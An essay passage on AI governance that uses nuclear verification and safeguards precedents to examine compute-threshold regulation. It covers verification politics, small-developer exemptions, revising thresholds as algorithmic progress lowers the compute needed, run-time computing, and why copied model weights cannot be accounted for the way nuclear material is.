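How large a hidden training run a regulator should be able to find, and how soon, is a political choice that no instrument can settle. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that what counts as "adequate" verification is settled politically. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a calculation by seismologists. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

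Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this to an agreement between the United States and China to declare training runs above a set amount of compute. The two governments would have to agree on how large an undetected run they could tolerate, how likely detection should be, and how to total the compute of a run spread over many sites. Technical evidence would narrow the range of answers, but opponents of the agreement could still present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

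Monitoring also creates a circular problem. A rival would learn from chip logs when a laboratory runs its experiments, how reliable its machines are and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents at home then use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying returns. Daley wants monitors to collect only what shows compliance, and to let the inspected side verify what they kept. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

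The dispute over lowering the SQ supports Daley's argument, because it involved cost as well as physics. But it also shows a danger in that argument, since "adequate" can come to mean whatever governments already pay for. Daley's proposal that experts test the methods in advance and publish the remaining uncertainty would help, because the public could then see what uncertainty a government had accepted.

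### Small holders

Both sets of nuclear rules make allowances for very small amounts, and compute thresholds reasonably do the same for small developers. Erben and colleagues warn that a low threshold would burden research institutions and smaller companies, and that the Commission might lack the staff to examine every developer above it. In the higher projections they cite, hundreds of models exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026.

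The IAEA revised its small quantities protocols because it had been relying on countries' own claims that they qualified. A compute rule could require every owner of a sizeable cluster to file a short yearly declaration. This would be a small burden, and making a false declaration would be an offence, which a regulator could prove more easily than a hidden training run.

However, unlike a nuclear exemption, which depends on what the holder has, an AI exemption depends on what the developer did. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of its original training, according to work that Ansari cites. A firm could therefore own and modify a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train while using less than 10^24 itself, and remain exempt. Basing the exemption on which models a firm holds would close this gap for models whose developers keep the weights private, but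 not for models whose weights are already published, because anybody can download them.

### Revising the number

The European threshold is easier to change than the SQ or the category amounts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any legal threshold must be adjustable. The difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower it.

Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues give two reasons to raise it: regulators can examine only so many models, and a danger may shrink as society learns to defend against it. They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, raising it to 10^26 immediately, and lowering it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models.

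A compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs suits a regulator who wants to find the largest models, but it would soon stop tracking any particular danger. If the largest runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 operations would have to rise to about 2 × 10^26 in two years to keep up with them. On Ho's middle estimate, a threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability would have to fall to 10^23. The two thresholds would then be about 2,000 times apart, so no single number could serve both purposes.

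Tiers based on the largest training run can also miss the newest models. According to a September 2025 item in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on further training of a smaller model.

Critics asked for an eightfold cut in the significant quantity for plutonium 27 years after the estimate behind the figure. For AI, a fixed compute threshold becomes too high much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

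| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for an eightfold fall | What 10^25 FLOP becomes after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 3 years | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and depends on weights assigned by judgement. All the estimates rest on small sets of models and on benchmarks that developers may train for. Ho reports a criticism that an estimate in one of his papers could be up to nine times too fast. But even the slowest rate in the table would produce, in three years, as large a change as critics of the SQ wanted after 27 years.

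Regularly revising the compute threshold is therefore only a partial answer. It can keep a list of the largest models up to date indefinitely, but to still cover every model with a given ability, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold until it applied to universities and small firms, and then to single machines. Barnett expects that compute rules would probably become infeasible at some point if progress continued, for example if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

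### Ability that comes after training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing when it answers, for example by letting it reason longer or choose the best of many answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more computing at run time. The first model would be above the European threshold and the second well below it. The threshold rules that Ansari compares, in the European Union, the United States and Britain, put no duty on run-time computing. The nuclear equivalent would be uranium that could become more enriched in storage after an official had assigned its category.

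Erben and colleagues leave run-time computing out of the count because they regard it as happening after the developer's work is done. That reason is weak where the developer sells run-time reasoning as part of the product. It better justifies leaving out what customers do, such as connecting a model to tools and letting it work for hours.

Capability tests answer most of this objection, as long as testers give the model as much run-time computing as its users will have and repeat the tests when that amount rises. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the tiers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use still leave a gap, because they specify what the developer must do as a model's ability rises but little about which customers may have access to that ability.

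Regulators could also monitor the use of models directly. Of the 20 methods that *Beyond Training* assesses, 15 build on technology that commercial providers already use. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. This monitoring also records what individual users ask, which raises much harder privacy questions than a log of one company's training run. Barnett adds that reaching a dangerous level through run-time computing might take so much of it that only large, already monitored clusters could do it, which would favour watching hardware.

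### Copies

The most serious objection is that a model becomes hard to track once it is trained. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training also routinely spreads copies over many machines, and developers save many versions along the way. If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, the company could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

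Nuclear accounting works because someone who steals 2 kilograms of plutonium leaves the store 2 kilograms short. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the same accounting would show zero material unaccounted for (MUF) even if all the weights were stolen.

Accounting for compute is a safeguard only until the model exists. After that, the useful nuclear precedent is physical protection, and the model's tier should depend on what it can do in tests. Security for models has less margin for error than security for plutonium, because police can recover stolen plutonium but nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy of a stolen file.

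This makes the timing of detection decisive. Daley writes that a system that finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Aiming for warning is also the best answer to the objection that compute is a poor measure of ability. Daley's agreement would require each country to declare its large runs in advance and let the other monitor them, so that neither is taken by surprise, but it would not cap what either could build. A badly placed reporting threshold would lead to an unnecessary report or a missed one, and the parties could move it before the next run, whereas a badly placed cap would ban harmless models or permit dangerous ones.

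A threshold can be less exact if it only triggers a warning, but both sides still have to want the warnings. Daley points out that a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to announce its training runs, since a warning would help its rival catch up.
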